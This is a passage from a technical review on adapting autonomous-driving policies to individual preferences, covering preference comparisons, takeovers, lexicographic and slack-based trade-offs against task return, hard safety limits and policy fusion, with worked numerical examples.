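This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two trajectories to choose from. If the two trips have equal returns, the person chooses each one 50% of the time. If trip 1's return is higher by 1, the person chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. The system adjusts its estimate of the reward to make the observed answers as probable as possible. If it gave the observed answer a probability of 88%, the penalty is 0.13 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.88). The penalty for the opposite answer would have been 2.13.

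A comparison contains much less information than a demonstration. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a choice between two options provides at most one bit, enough to halve the possibilities. Ten perfect questions could single out one of 1,024 candidate rewards, but careless questions lose most of that information. Suppose a car has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would halve that range if they could answer, but hardly anyone could tell the difference.

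The remedy is to choose the question with the largest value of

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | preference)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the car's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the preferences they might have. When the choice is between 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour, both terms are close to one bit, so the gain is close to zero. When it is between 21 and 29, the car is just as unsure, but most people would know their answer, so the gain is much larger. An earlier method used something like the first term alone, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that under that method no question scores higher than showing the same trip twice. They also subtract a penalty for the person's time, and the car stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty.

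### Questions during the drive

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, choose questions by how much the answer should improve the car's next decision, because learning more about a person is only useful if it changes how the car drives. Before the car has a user, they train it to drive for many possible preferences about lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. On the road, the car keeps a probability for each possible preference and updates these probabilities after every answer.

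Suppose the car is stuck behind a slower one, and its driver is equally likely to be impatient or calm. An impatient driver would value overtaking at 10 and slowing down at 6, while a calm one would value them at 4 and 8. If the car doesn't ask, either action is worth 7 on average. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it can choose the action the driver prefers, which is worth 10 or 8, for an average of 9. The question is therore worth 2, and the car asks it when that value exceeds a threshold set in advance. If both kinds of driver would rather slow down, the question is worth nothing, however little the car knows about its driver.

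In the user study, 22 people stated a preferred lane and speed, then answered questions from a simulated car through a web page. Each of them tried three ways of choosing the questions:

| When the car asks | Questions | Difference from preferred speed | Time in preferred lane | "Drove the way I wanted" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer is valuable | 8.2 | 7.9% | 56% | 5.4 |
| When the car is uncertain | 10.3 | 14.7% | 51% | 4.7 |
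| At random | 8.8 | 11.3% | 47% | 4.3 |

The gain in speed is convincing, but the differences in lane use are about as large as their margins of error. The cars that asked when uncertain did poorly partly because they repeated an average of 8.5 questions, while the new method repeated none. All three versions asked questions, so the study doesn't show how much better they were than a car that never asks. Myers and colleagues told participants to answer consistently with the preferences they had just written down, so the study tested whether the car could recover a preference they already had in mind. That is easier than discovering a preference someone has never put into words. The method also needs an immediate answer, which a driver in city traffic may not have time to give.

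The number of questions grows quickly with the number of things to learn. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) tuned five weights that set how strongly a car avoids accelerating, braking, cornering forces and two kinds of jerk. In each round, the car drives two laps of a 2.4 km track, each with a different set of weights, and the passenger picks the better lap. The system then updates its estimate of how much the passenger would like every other set of weights and chooses the next pair.

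To reduce the number of rounds needed, the researchers first used real laps by skilled drivers to build a model that stands in for the passenger. It chooses whichever simulated lap looks more like human driving. They started with its 243 clearest choices and marked them as less reliable than the passenger's own answers, so that the passenger could overrule them. In one run, the standard method needed about 60 rounds to match what this informed method achieved in its first. The informed method therefore avoided nearly 290 km of test laps, many of them uncomfortable because the standard method also tried extreme styles.

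These figures come from a simulated passenger that suited the method. Theiner and colleagues had 22 laps in five driving styles. They built the stand-in from four of the styles and used the fifth as the passenger. The stand-in and the passenger both judged laps by their resemblance to human driving on the same track. A real passenger who wanted something that none of those drivers did would get less help from the head start, and might need extra rounds to undo it.

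### Racing styles and unreliable answers

People sometimes contradict themselves, and the standard way of fitting a Bradley-Terry model is highly sensitive to contradictions. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from a score for how well a reward matches a person's comparisons. Leaving ties aside, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the number of comparisons where the reward matches the person's answer, minus the number where it doesn't, divided by the total. It ranges from −1 for no matches to 1 for a perfect match. A reward that matches eight answers out of ten scores (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

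The coefficient can help people who write rewards by hand. Eleven researchers and engineers tried to set the eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander to match an expert's judgements. Six of them could see the coefficient, and landers trained with their weights touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

A computer can't easily learn from the coefficient directly, because it jumps when an answer flips from disagreement to agreement and is flat everywhere else. Muslimani and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve:

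Soft-TAC = average of y·tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where y is 1 if the person chose trip 1 and −1 if they chose trip 2, and α sets how steep the curve is. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, and this changes how much attention training pays to surprising answers. Suppose the current reward rates the rejected trip 3 points higher than the chosen one. Standard training pushes to correct this with 95% of its maximum force. With α = 1, Soft-TAC pushes with 1%, in effect treating the answer as a slip. That is helpful when it was one. But a driver who nearly always likes short gaps and wants long ones in the rain will also give a few answers that contradict the rest, and the method may discard those too.

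The researchers tried it in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. From 118 comparisons between recorded races, they learned one reward for aggressive driving and another for timid driving, each with two adjustable weights, a bonus for overtaking and a penalty for collisions. The aggressive reward gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 and collisions almost none, while the timid reward gave overtaking no weight and collisions 2.4. In the game's default reward, both weights are 0.5. Cars trained with the aggressive reward overtook more, collided more, left the track more often and finished in better places than the timid ones. The timid cars also finished in worse places than cars with the default reward, so their style made them worse at the task.

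Comparisons can therefore produce clearly different ways of racing. However, the researchers defined the two styles themselves and ranked the races by collisions, overtaking attempts and excursions off the track, rather than by anyone's taste. They also evaluated the policies from each training run that best showed the intended style, which makes the contrast between the styles look larger.

### Takeovers, and what silence is worth

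When a person takes over from the car, they provide a comparison without being asked: in situation s, the policy was about to take action aₙ, and the person took aₕ instead. A common method puts the policy's probabilities for these two actions into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of returns. If the policy gave 60% to holding its speed and 20% to braking, and the person braked, the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Training then changes the policy to raise this probability. Another method, MEReQ, uses takeovers to infer a reward that it adds to the original one.

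One difficulty is that a good supervisor takes over early. The car then never gets into the dangerous situations further on, and doesn't learn what to do in them. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, deal with this by predicting where the car was heading. Their method works as follows:

1. The system predicts the car's next ten steps, about one second of driving, and draws them on the person's screen.
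2. If the person foresees a crash or some other failure, they take over and drive.
3. The system records the person's action as better than the policy's, both in the current situation and in the next few predicted ones.
4. It trains the policy on these comparisons, and also to imitate what the person did.

The third step assumes that the same correction would still be right a moment later. Steering left away from a barrier makes sense for a few tenths of a second, but after a full second it might put the car in the next lane. Extending the correction over four predicted steps worked best, and success fell when the researchers extended it further.

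With a person supervising in a driving simulator, the policy completed 76% of its test trips after 10,000 training steps, of which the person drove 2,900. The best rival method completed 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human driving. In separate trials with a program as the supervisor, the full method reached 81%, compared with 42% for imitation alone and 4% for the comparisons alone. Each takeover also serves as a short demonstration, and the policy needed to learn from these demonstrations as well as from the comparisons.

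All of this concerns competence more than preference. Cai and colleagues judge success by whether the car arrives, and their supervisors step in to prevent failures. A passenger who feels safe but would prefer to be one lane to the left has little reason to intervene.

Long stretches without a takeover don't reliably show that a driver approves of how the car is driving. Suppose a driver who dislikes the car's lane takes over in 10% of minutes, and a contented driver takes over in 1%, for unrelated reasons. If the car starts out undecided between the two, one takeover raises the probability that the driver is dissatisfied from 50% to 91%, while one minute without a takeover raises the probability that the driver is content only to 52%. Thirty such minutes would raise it to about 95%, but only if the driver was paying attention the whole time and each minute counts as independent evidence.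 A driver who was reading, or who disliked the lane but didn't think it worth correcting, wouldn't take over either. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by building comparisons only from takeovers.

A system can also ask the passenger to judge each decision it makes. In *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) had four people ride in a simulated car that came up behind a slower one and then, at random, either changed lane or stayed. The gaps and the speed of a car approaching in the next lane varied from trial to trial. The passenger approved or disapproved of each decision, and since there were only two options, disapproving of one counted as preferring the other. Models fitted to each person predicted their choices with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for non-personalized models, though four people are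 too few to show how large the advantage would be in general. Liu and colleagues chose this procedure over demonstrations because it suits passengers who have never driven, but judging every decision would be tiresome on a real journey.

### Effort and typical errors

| Evidence | What the person does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Drives: about a minute each for Huang and colleagues, 32–51 minutes per pair for Morales and Ferreri | Limits, mistakes and passing circumstances look like preferences |
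| Comparisons | Answers about 8 questions for Myers and colleagues, or judges dozens of pairs of laps in the standard method that Theiner and colleagues tested | The options are too alike, or the answer reflects something other than taste |
| Takeovers | Watches throughout, and drives 29% of the steps for Cai and colleagues | Fear of failure drowns out mild dislikes |

Demonstrations require no extra work from someone who drives anyway. Each comparison takes little time, but it interrupts the person, who has to experience or imagine both options. Supervision is the most tiring of the three because the person has to stay attentive even when nothing happens.

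A person's beliefs about the car can also distort their comparisons. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) split people into three groups of 46. One group watched a video of a self-driving car behaving well, another watched a video of it drifting between lanes and crashing, and the third saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

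Participants were judging how to improve a car in general, so the experiment doesn't measure personal taste directly, but it suggests that a new owner who asks for a two-second gap may be expressing distrust of the car's brakes. If so, the preference will fade as trust grows, and a car that learned it in the first week will keep driving too cautiously. Dandekar and colleagues think such answers can still be useful, because a labeller who allows for a car's clumsiness can give it better guidance. In their grid-world simulations, a policy that made random moves half the time did better with labels that accounted for those moves than with labels based on perfect control (a return of −7.4 against −8.5). They recommend showing people how the car actually behaves before asking them anything.

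Demonstrations and questions can also make up for each other's gaps. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a system learns at least as much by collecting demonstrations before asking questions as by doing the reverse. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the system can choose better questions once it roughly knows what the person prefers. The proof assumes that demonstrations reflect what the person wants, with some noise. However, a study that Bıyık and colleagues cite found that drivers may want a car to drive more timidly than they do, in which case their demonstrations would mislead the system. If the system gives those demonstrations too much weight, it will become nearly certain that the driver likes short gaps, calculate that questions would add little information, and never ask any.

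## How much of the task may be given up for a preference?

A car that has estimated what its driver likes must still decide what to do when the driver's favourite way of driving is worse for the task. Suppose the car can spend a trip in the left, middle or right lane. The driver likes the right lane, but slow lorries use it. Each lane has a task return, v, and a preference score, u, which is the total preference reward over the trip. The last three columns show the sum of v and u, with a different weight on u in each.

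| Lane | v | u | v + 0.5u | v + 0.6u | v + 0.7u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Middle | 39 | 1.5 | 39.75 | 39.9 | 40.05 |
| Right | 34 | 10 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

### One weight for both scores

The most common rule picks the policy π with the highest weighted sum,

v(π) + w·u(π).

The weight w is the amount of task return that one point of preference is worth. The left lane scores highest at w = 0.5 and the right lane at w = 0.7. The middle lane beats the left only if w is above 0.67 and beats the right only if w is below 0.59, so it is not the best choice at any weight. At w = 0.6, the best choice switches from the left lane to the right, and the task loss jumps from 0 to 6.

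A weighted sum never selects an option that a mixture of other options beats, and a mixture of the left and right lanes slightly beats the middle lane. A car that took the right lane on 15% of its trips and the left lane on the rest would average a preference score of 1.5, the same as the middle lane's, and a slightly higher task return of 39.1. The margin is tiny. If the middle lane had a task return of 39.2, the weighted sum would select it at any weight from 0.54 to 0.61.

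Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2024), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization*, found the same gap in a simple problem where a robot had to get past two obstacles on a path that was short but also kept its distance from them. Changing the weights produced only a small subset of the good compromises, and finer tuning couldn't have produced the rest. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three policies where using a weighted sum can produce two of them but not the one with the highest value.

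Wilde and colleagues replace the sum with a maximum, so that the largest weighted cost decides:

cost = max(w₁f₁, w₂f₂) + ρ(f₁ + f₂).

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two costs, and ρ is a tiny number that breaks ties. In the lane example, let f₁ be the task return lost (0, 1 and 6) and f₂ the preference score missed (10, 8.5 and 0). With weights of 1 and 0.5, the costs of the three lanes are about 5, 4.25 and 6, so the rule selects the middle lane. With suitable weights, this rule can select any option that no other option beats on both scores. However, it needs more computation, because finding the best path through a road network is much harder with this rule than with a sum.

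Under both rules, nobody can tell from the weight how much of the task the car may give up. The weighted sum that Palattuparambil and colleagues tried did too little for the user on the motorway and for the task on the grid. Errors in the preference scores make this problem worse. With w = 0.4, the car correctly stays in the left lane. But if the system's preference scores are twice what they should be, the right lane's total rises to 42, and the car gives up 6 points of task return for a preference the driver doesn't hold that strongly.

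### The task first, with or without some slack

Strict priority lets the preference decide only between policies that do the task equally well. With v* as the best possible task return, the rule is

maximise u(π) among policies with v(π) = v*.

Only the left lane earns 40, so the car takes the left lane. A weighted sum with a very small weight on preference would choose the same lane here, but no weight is small enough for every case. If two policies differed by 0.001 in task return and by 10 in preference, the weight would have to be below 0.0001, and a closer pair would need an even smaller one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a general condition under which no single reward can express a person's priorities, so a system has to keep two rewards and compare them in order.

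Researchers are still improving the training methods for strict priority. *LPPG-RL* (2025) argues that weighted sums are an inefficient way to achieve it, because one would have to train policies for many different weights and then search for the one that respects the priority order. Its own method trains a single policy in small steps, projecting each step so that the update respects that order.

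Strict priority works poorly in driving because exact ties are rare. A system estimates returns from a limited number of trips, so two equally good policies will nearly always get slightly different estimates. Noise then determines which policy is chosen, and the driver's preference has no effect.

An allowed task loss, δ, fixes this:

maximise u(π) among policies with v(π) ≥ v* − δ.

If the allowed loss δ is 2, the left and middle lanes qualify, and the car takes the middle lane because the driver prefers it. If δ is below 1, the car takes the left lane, and if δ is 6 or more, it takes the right. Allowing a loss of 2 out of 40 is the same as setting the cut-off for near-optimal policies at α = 0.95. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call the allowed loss "slack" and apply it to a semi-autonomous car whose driver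 wants a short trip but also wants to do little of the driving.

This rule limits the damage from a badly learned preference. If the system doubles all the preference scores by mistake, the car still takes the middle lane and loses 1 point. Even with a completely wrong preference, the car can't lose more than 2 points, provided the task returns are right.

The rule also gives the task no weight inside the limit, which can lead to odd choices. Suppose another route had a task return of 38 and a preference score of 1.6. The car would choose it over the middle lane, losing one more point of task return to gain a tenth of a point of preference. A small weight on the task inside the limit would prevent this. The formula also doesn't determine what δ should be or who should choose it.

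*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes three forms of the limit: a fixed threshold (at least 38), an absolute slack (within 2 of the best) and a relative slack (within 5% of the best). All three admit the same lanes on an ordinary day. On a congested day, when the lanes might earn 30, 29 and 24, no lane meets the fixed threshold. The absolute slack still allows a loss of 2, but the relative slack allows only 1.5.

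Many planners apply the slack to each action instead of the whole trip. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) first finds the best value for the most important objective, keeps every action whose value is within a small ε of it, and chooses among those using the next objective. Over 50 steps, the losses can add up to 50ε, so a car that may lose at most 2 points over the trip can allow only 0.04 per step. That limit would rule out a single manoeuvre that loses 1 point, even if the rest of the trip lost nothing.

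The order of priorities may depend on the situation. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) ranks a semi-autonomous car's objectives differently in different parts of a city. The planner makes sure the combined policy has no cycles. Without that check, the car could cross a boundary under one ranking and turn straight back under the next.

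### A limit on the average is not a limit on each trip

So far the limit has applied to each trip. If it applies only to the average over many trips, the car can take the right lane on a third of its trips and the left lane on the others. The mean task loss is then 6/3 = 2, which meets the limit, and the mean preference score is 10/3 = 3.33, more than twice the middle lane's score. Mixing the middle and right lanes gives a slightly lower mean score of 3.2.

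However, the loss on every right-lane trip is 6, three times the limit, and the driver gets nothing they like on any left-lane trip. Whether that is acceptable depends on the person. A commuter might enjoy two quick drives and a slow, pleasant one, but in a shared car, a passenger who wasn't on the two quick trips may get the slow one.

Training can produce this mixture unintentionally. Systems are often kept within an average limit by adjusting a weight as they learn, so that the task counts for more when the average loss is above the limit and for less when it is below. In the lane example, the weight settles at w = 0.6, where the left and right lanes tie, and the system meets the limit by splitting trips between them. This method misses the middle lane for the same reason as any other weighted sum.

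Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, use a trip to the airport to show that the fastest route on average is not always the best one. Driving takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten, but three hours when there is an accident. The underground always takes an hour. Driving is faster on average, at 54 minutes, but a traveller whose flight closes in 90 minutes should take the underground. Shao and colleagues score policies by a weighted sum of averages, so their method would need an extra objective for lateness to distinguish this traveller from one who only wants the shortest average journey.

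The same example shows that a per-trip limit can't guarantee the outcome of every trip, because any trip can run into a jam. The limit has to apply either to the expected return when the car chooses how to drive, or to the chance of a bad result, such as by allowing at most 5% of trips to have a return below 38.

### Preference as a tie-breaker

*Breaking the Tie* (Tripathi, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Colorado, tries to derive the limit from the task itself. It treats a preference as a tie-breaker. Suppose two coffee shops lie on equally long routes to work and sell the same coffee at the same prices, but one plays loud music in the morning. Someone who wants a calm start picks the other. If they still pick the quiet shop when it is slightly further away, Tripathi says that they perceive the two as equivalent, so the preference still breaks the tie. A very long detour would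 be unreasonable, and the thesis looks for the point where it becomes so.

"Perceive as equivalent" is a doubtful description of how people choose. A person who knowingly walks five extra minutes for some quiet is trading time for quiet, which a weighted sum describes better. The tie-breaker account makes more sense as a rule for the machine, which should treat small differences in task return as ties.

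To decide what counts as small, Tripathi uses the fact that even the best policy has good and bad days:

1. Train the best policy for the task and run it many times in an environment with some randomness.
2. Record the returns, and set the threshold at the value that 95% of them exceed.
3. Learn the person's reward from their demonstrations by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and train a policy on it.
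4. Run that policy many times and compare its returns with the threshold.

The system accepts the person's policy if all its returns lie within the bounds and rejects it if they all lie outside. If only some returns are within the bounds, the system learns only from the trajectories that produced them.

The driving test used a simulated three-lane motorway with random noise in the vehicles' speed and steering. The car had to last 30 steps without a collision, and earned reward for driving at a suitable speed, keeping its distance and rarely changing lanes. Tripathi compared two driving styles, both recorded with keyboard controls. One driver sped, overtook often, kept too close and eventually crashed, and the policy for this style fell outside the bounds. The other driver sometimes sped or got too close but never crashed, and part of this driver's range of returns fell within them. A policy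 trained only on the acceptable trajectories no longer drove dangerously.

This is weak evidence for the threshold, because crashing reduced the reward so much that almost any threshold would have excluded the first driver. The harder cases are drivers who are safe but slow, or who prefer a slightly slower lane, and the motorway test included none of them.

The threshold is also hard to justify in principle, because it depends on how unpredictable the traffic is, which has little to do with how much a person may reasonably give up. Suppose returns in the left lane follow a bell curve around 40. If their standard deviation is 1, the threshold is about 38.4, and the middle lane passes. In calmer traffic, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold rises to 39.2 and the middle lane fails. In chaotic traffic, with a standard deviation of 4, it drops to 33.4, and even the right lane passes.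 So the driver gets the most freedom when returns are least certain, which is the opposite of what most people would want from a safety rule. Tripathi calls the bound "very strict" and hopes to relax it, but how strict it is depends on the traffic.

This method produces a number without anyone having to invent one, and a loss smaller than the ordinary variation between trips is hard to notice on any one trip. But a loss that comes from a preference recurs on every trip, so it adds up over a year of commuting, whereas the ordinary variation cancels out.

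Filtering trajectories by their returns can also let risky driving through, because a driver who takes a risk and gets away with it can still earn a high return on that trip. If the driver takes the same risk on several trips, the filter may discard only those that went badly. Tripathi suggests separate thresholds for individual features as future work, and a threshold on the gap to the car ahead would catch some of these cases.

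### Asking only where the task leaves room

Designers can also define the task before involving the person. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, first train the best policy for a baseline reward that engineers write in advance. They then show people pairs of trajectories and ask which they prefer. They train a second reward from the answers and use both rewards to find policies that include the behaviour people liked. In a user study, they used real answers to train a policy for social navigation, which means moving among people in a way those people find acceptable.

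The baseline reduces the number of questions people have to answer. They don't have to keep telling a robot not to run into pedestrians, so they can focus on matters the engineers couldn't settle, such as how much room to leave when passing someone. In the lane example, if the baseline had already excluded the right lane, the only question left would be whether the person prefers the left lane or the middle one.

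However, the method aims for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy is better on one objective without being worse on another. That condition doesn't limit the task loss. All three lanes meet it. Even the right lane, with its loss of 6, is Pareto-optimal because no other lane offers as much of what the driver likes. Somebody still has to choose among the lanes by one of the other rules.

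### Limits that no preference can move

An allowed loss applies to the total return, and a total can hide one very dangerous moment. A hard limit applies to every step:

maximise v(π) + w·u(π) among policies with c(s,a) ≤ L at every step.

Here c measures some danger and L is the most the designers permit. Suppose the hard limit requires a gap of at least one second, and lorries merging into the right lane would leave the car with less. The limit then rules out the right lane, however high its preference score. With only two lanes left, a weighted sum can now select the middle lane, at any weight above 0.67. A hard limit doesn't choose between the policies it permits, so it always needs another rule to do that.

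Researchers working with Mitsubishi Electric built a driving system on this principle. Menner, Berntorp and colleagues tested it with four drivers in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning* (2019), and a longer paper, *Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning* (2020), tested it with five. They adjusted the settings of an existing motion planner to each driver rather than training a new policy. The planner already had rules for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Learning can't change those rules, so the car drives as much like the person as it can within them.

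The planner has four requirements: stay near the centre of the lane, hold a target speed, avoid uncomfortable acceleration and keep a distance from other vehicles. From a recording, the system learns how far the driver lets each one slip. If a driver's deviations from a requirement have variance σ², the planner's penalty for missing it by d is roughly

d²/(2σ²),

so a requirement the driver rarely breaks gets a large weight. Driver 3, who had professional training, held the target speed closely. The same departure from that speed counts about eight times as much for this driver's planner as for Driver 1's, leaving aside the links between requirements. The system is therefore a weighted sum inside hard limits.

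It also learns the distance at which other vehicles begin to matter, calculated as a minimum distance plus a time multiplied by the car's speed. At 50 km/h, this distance is about 111 metres for Driver 2, the most cautious of the five, and about 50 metres for Driver 3. The planner is allowed to miss this learned requirement, but not to break the rule against collisions.

Each driver drove for 30 minutes in a simulator. The planner started with settings common to all five drivers and gradually shifted towards each driver's own, giving the two equal weight after five minutes of data. The common settings gave a speed of 36 km/h on one bend. Driver 3's planner took that bend at 41 km/h after five minutes of data and at 49 km/h after thirty, while Driver 2's ended up at 25 km/h. The planners didn't copy every habit. Three drivers went over the 50 km/h target on the straight, but their planners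 almost never did. Driver 5 cornered gently but wandered from the centre of the lane, and the planner copied only the gentle cornering.

Those results show real personalisation, but also how much a hard limit can still allow. On a tighter bend with a radius of 25 metres, which none of the drivers had driven, Driver 3's planner averaged 48.2 km/h and Driver 2's averaged 13.8. At the faster speed, the sideways acceleration is about 7.2 m/s², nearly three-quarters of gravity. That is close to Driver 3's highest in the simulator, where the drivers in the 2019 study used a gaming steering wheel and presumably felt no cornering force. The planner broke none of its rules, but a passenger might well want a limit on cornering too.

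Some newer systems let preferences change the safety limit itself. In *Drive My Way* (2026), a car that follows spoken-style instructions gets a safety reward whenever its time to collision, the time until it would hit another vehicle if neither changed course, stays above a threshold. The instruction sets that threshold, along with the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort. Because the safety reward is one term in a weighted sum, a policy can let the time to collision fall below the threshold and make up the lost reward by driving faster. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) is stricter, since users can change the weights on style but not the core driving reward. Even a fixed reward is weaker than a fixed limit, because it only reduces the policy's reward for an action that a limit would rule out.

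The 2025 planner with a small slack on each action offers something in between. Its first priority can be based on the worst moment of the trip instead of a total. When closeness to other cars is added up over the trip, a long stretch of empty road can make up for one near miss, which can't happen if only the closest approach counts. The planner has to keep track of the worst moment so far, because after one close approach, another just as close doesn't worsen the result on this measure.

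## How can an already trained policy be adapted to one person?

Adaptation starts from a finished task policy and changes it to suit one person, while trying to keep what the policy already does well. Rules for trading task return against preference require someone to score both and then train or plan with the scores, which a manufacturer would struggle to do for every customer. Training a policy from scratch can take millions of simulated steps, and the task reward may be unavailable, for example because the policy learned by imitating recorded drivers or because a supplier delivered the finished network without its reward.

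### Fusing a task policy with a preference policy

Palattuparambil and colleagues made their third-lane motorway policy this way, with a method they call dynamic policy fusion. It needs no new driving, because it reuses trips saved while the task policy was learning:

1. Someone scores 2,000 saved trips by how well each one suits the user.
2. A recurrent network, which reads a trip step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, learns to predict the final score from the situations and actions so far.
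3. On the road, the network predicts the final score for each action the car could take next. These predictions are the preference's version of Q, the return expected after an action.
4. The system turns both sets of values into probabilities and combines them.

The fourth step uses the formula with which Carreno-Medrano and colleagues modelled skill, P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/T), except that a setting called the temperature, T, replaces lack of skill. Applied to the task values, the formula gives the task policy, and applied to the predicted scores, it gives a preference policy. The fused policy is

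π_fused(a|s) ∝ √(π_task(a|s) × π_pref(a|s)).

Suppose the car can speed up, hold its speed or move right, and the user likes the right lane:

| Action | Task policy | Preference policy | Square root of product | Fused policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.31 |
| Hold speed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.38 |
| Move right | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.245 | 0.31 |

The fused policy favours holding speed, which neither original policy ranks first. Multiplying favours actions that have a reasonable probability under both policies, whereas a plain average would give 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 and so favour the other two actions. Multiplying isn't always better, since here the car neither gains speed nor gets closer to the lane its user likes.

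If a user wants exactly what the task policy already does, the two policies are identical, and multiplying them would turn probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Taking the square root restores the original probabilities. This made no difference in the experiments, because the car always took the most likely action, which the square root doesn't change.

In logarithms, the most likely fused action is the one with the largest Q_task/T_task + Q_pref/T_pref, so fusion is a weighted sum recalculated at every step. Raising the preference's temperature lowers its weight. The method does this automatically once the car has done enough of what the user likes:

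T_pref = max(T_min, T_max / (1 + exp(−(g − η)))).

Here g is a running total of how much the action chosen at each step raised the predicted score, minus the average for all available actions. Subtracting the average lets g rise even for a user who only wants to avoid something, because avoiding it is better than average. η is the threshold around which the preference starts to fade. On the motorway, T_task was 0.6 and T_pref could range from 0.3 to 5, so a point of preference value could count for from twice as much as a point of task value to about an eighth as much.

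In the example, multiplying the preference's temperature by five flattens its probabilities to 0.27, 0.34 and 0.39. The fused policy becomes 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21, and the car speeds up.

### What fusion gained and lost

| Test | Preference, before and after fusion | Task score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, user likes the third lane | 10.9 → 29.9 of 50 steps there | 40.25 → 39.27 |
| Motorway, user dislikes the first lane | 10.6 → 0.2 of 50 steps there | 39.59 → 38.80 |
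| Grid, user likes a region | 0.09 → 1.46 steps there per run | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Pong, user likes certain paddle positions | 8% → 56% of the time | 0.57 → 0.48 |

The threshold behind the third-lane figures is unclear. The main results list η as 0, but the same numbers appear under η = 2 in a separate comparison. In that comparison, η = 0 gave 25.1 steps in the third lane and a score of 40.02, so the car kept more of its task return than with η = 2 but spent less time in the user's preferred lane.

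In Pong, a win earned 1, a defeat 0 and a game that ran out of time 0.5. The drop in score is more serious than it looks, because the task policy won slightly more games than it lost, while the fused policy lost slightly more than it won.

The grid results show why the preference has to fade. With the best of several fixed temperatures, the fused policy kept returning to the favoured region and reached the target in only 60% of runs. With the changing temperature, it reached the target in every run. The researchers didn't report results for a fixed temperature on the motorway, so it's unclear how much the changing temperature helped there.

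Fading suits a wish the car can fulfil once, such as passing a certain place on the way. It suits a lasting preference less well, since a driver who likes the third lane presumably still likes it as much after forty minutes. The rule also responds to how much the preference has gained, not to how much the task has lost, so it does not limit task loss.

A program standing in for the user gave all the scores. A real person would have to watch and score 2,000 trips, would get tired, and would score them less exactly. Palattuparambil and colleagues found that performance drops with fewer scored trips, but they didn't test noisy scores.

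### Staying close to the task policy doesn't guarantee a small loss

Palattuparambil and colleagues also prove that the fused policy can't drift arbitrarily far from the task policy. They measure distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

Their theorem limits this divergence in terms of how much the two policies' values and temperatures differ. The calculation behind it comes down to

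KL(task‖fused) = ½ KL(task‖preference) + log K,

where K is the sum of the square roots, 0.79 in the example. K is never above 1, so log K is never positive, and the fused policy's divergence from the task policy is at most half the preference policy's. In the example the preference policy's is 0.90 and the fused policy's is 0.21.

This limits how much the probabilities change, but not how much the change harms task performance. Suppose the task policy pulls into a dangerously small gap with probability 0.001 at each step, and the adapted policy does so with probability 0.02. The divergence is only 0.016, but over 50 steps the chance of at least one such manoeuvre rises from 5% to 64%. If the manoeuvre were a harmless lane change, the divergence would be the same, but task performance would barely suffer.

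To turn a divergence into a limit on lost return, one also has to know how much a wrong action can reduce the return and how many steps there are for differences to build up. Even then, the limit is usually too loose to help. By a standard inequality, two policies with a divergence of 0.016 can choose differently at up to 9% of steps, which over 50 steps can mean at least one different choice on nearly every trip.

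The theorem also describes a policy that picks its actions at random according to the fused probabilities, but the tested policy always took the most likely action. In the example, it would hold speed every time rather than 38% of the time. A strong enough preference can also override the task policy. If the task policy gives odds of 99 to 1 against a lane change and the preference policy gives odds of 199 to 1 for it, the car changes lane. The evidence that fusion kept the car safe therefore comes from the simulator, where the collision count hardly changed.

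### How a policy's probabilities can replace its reward

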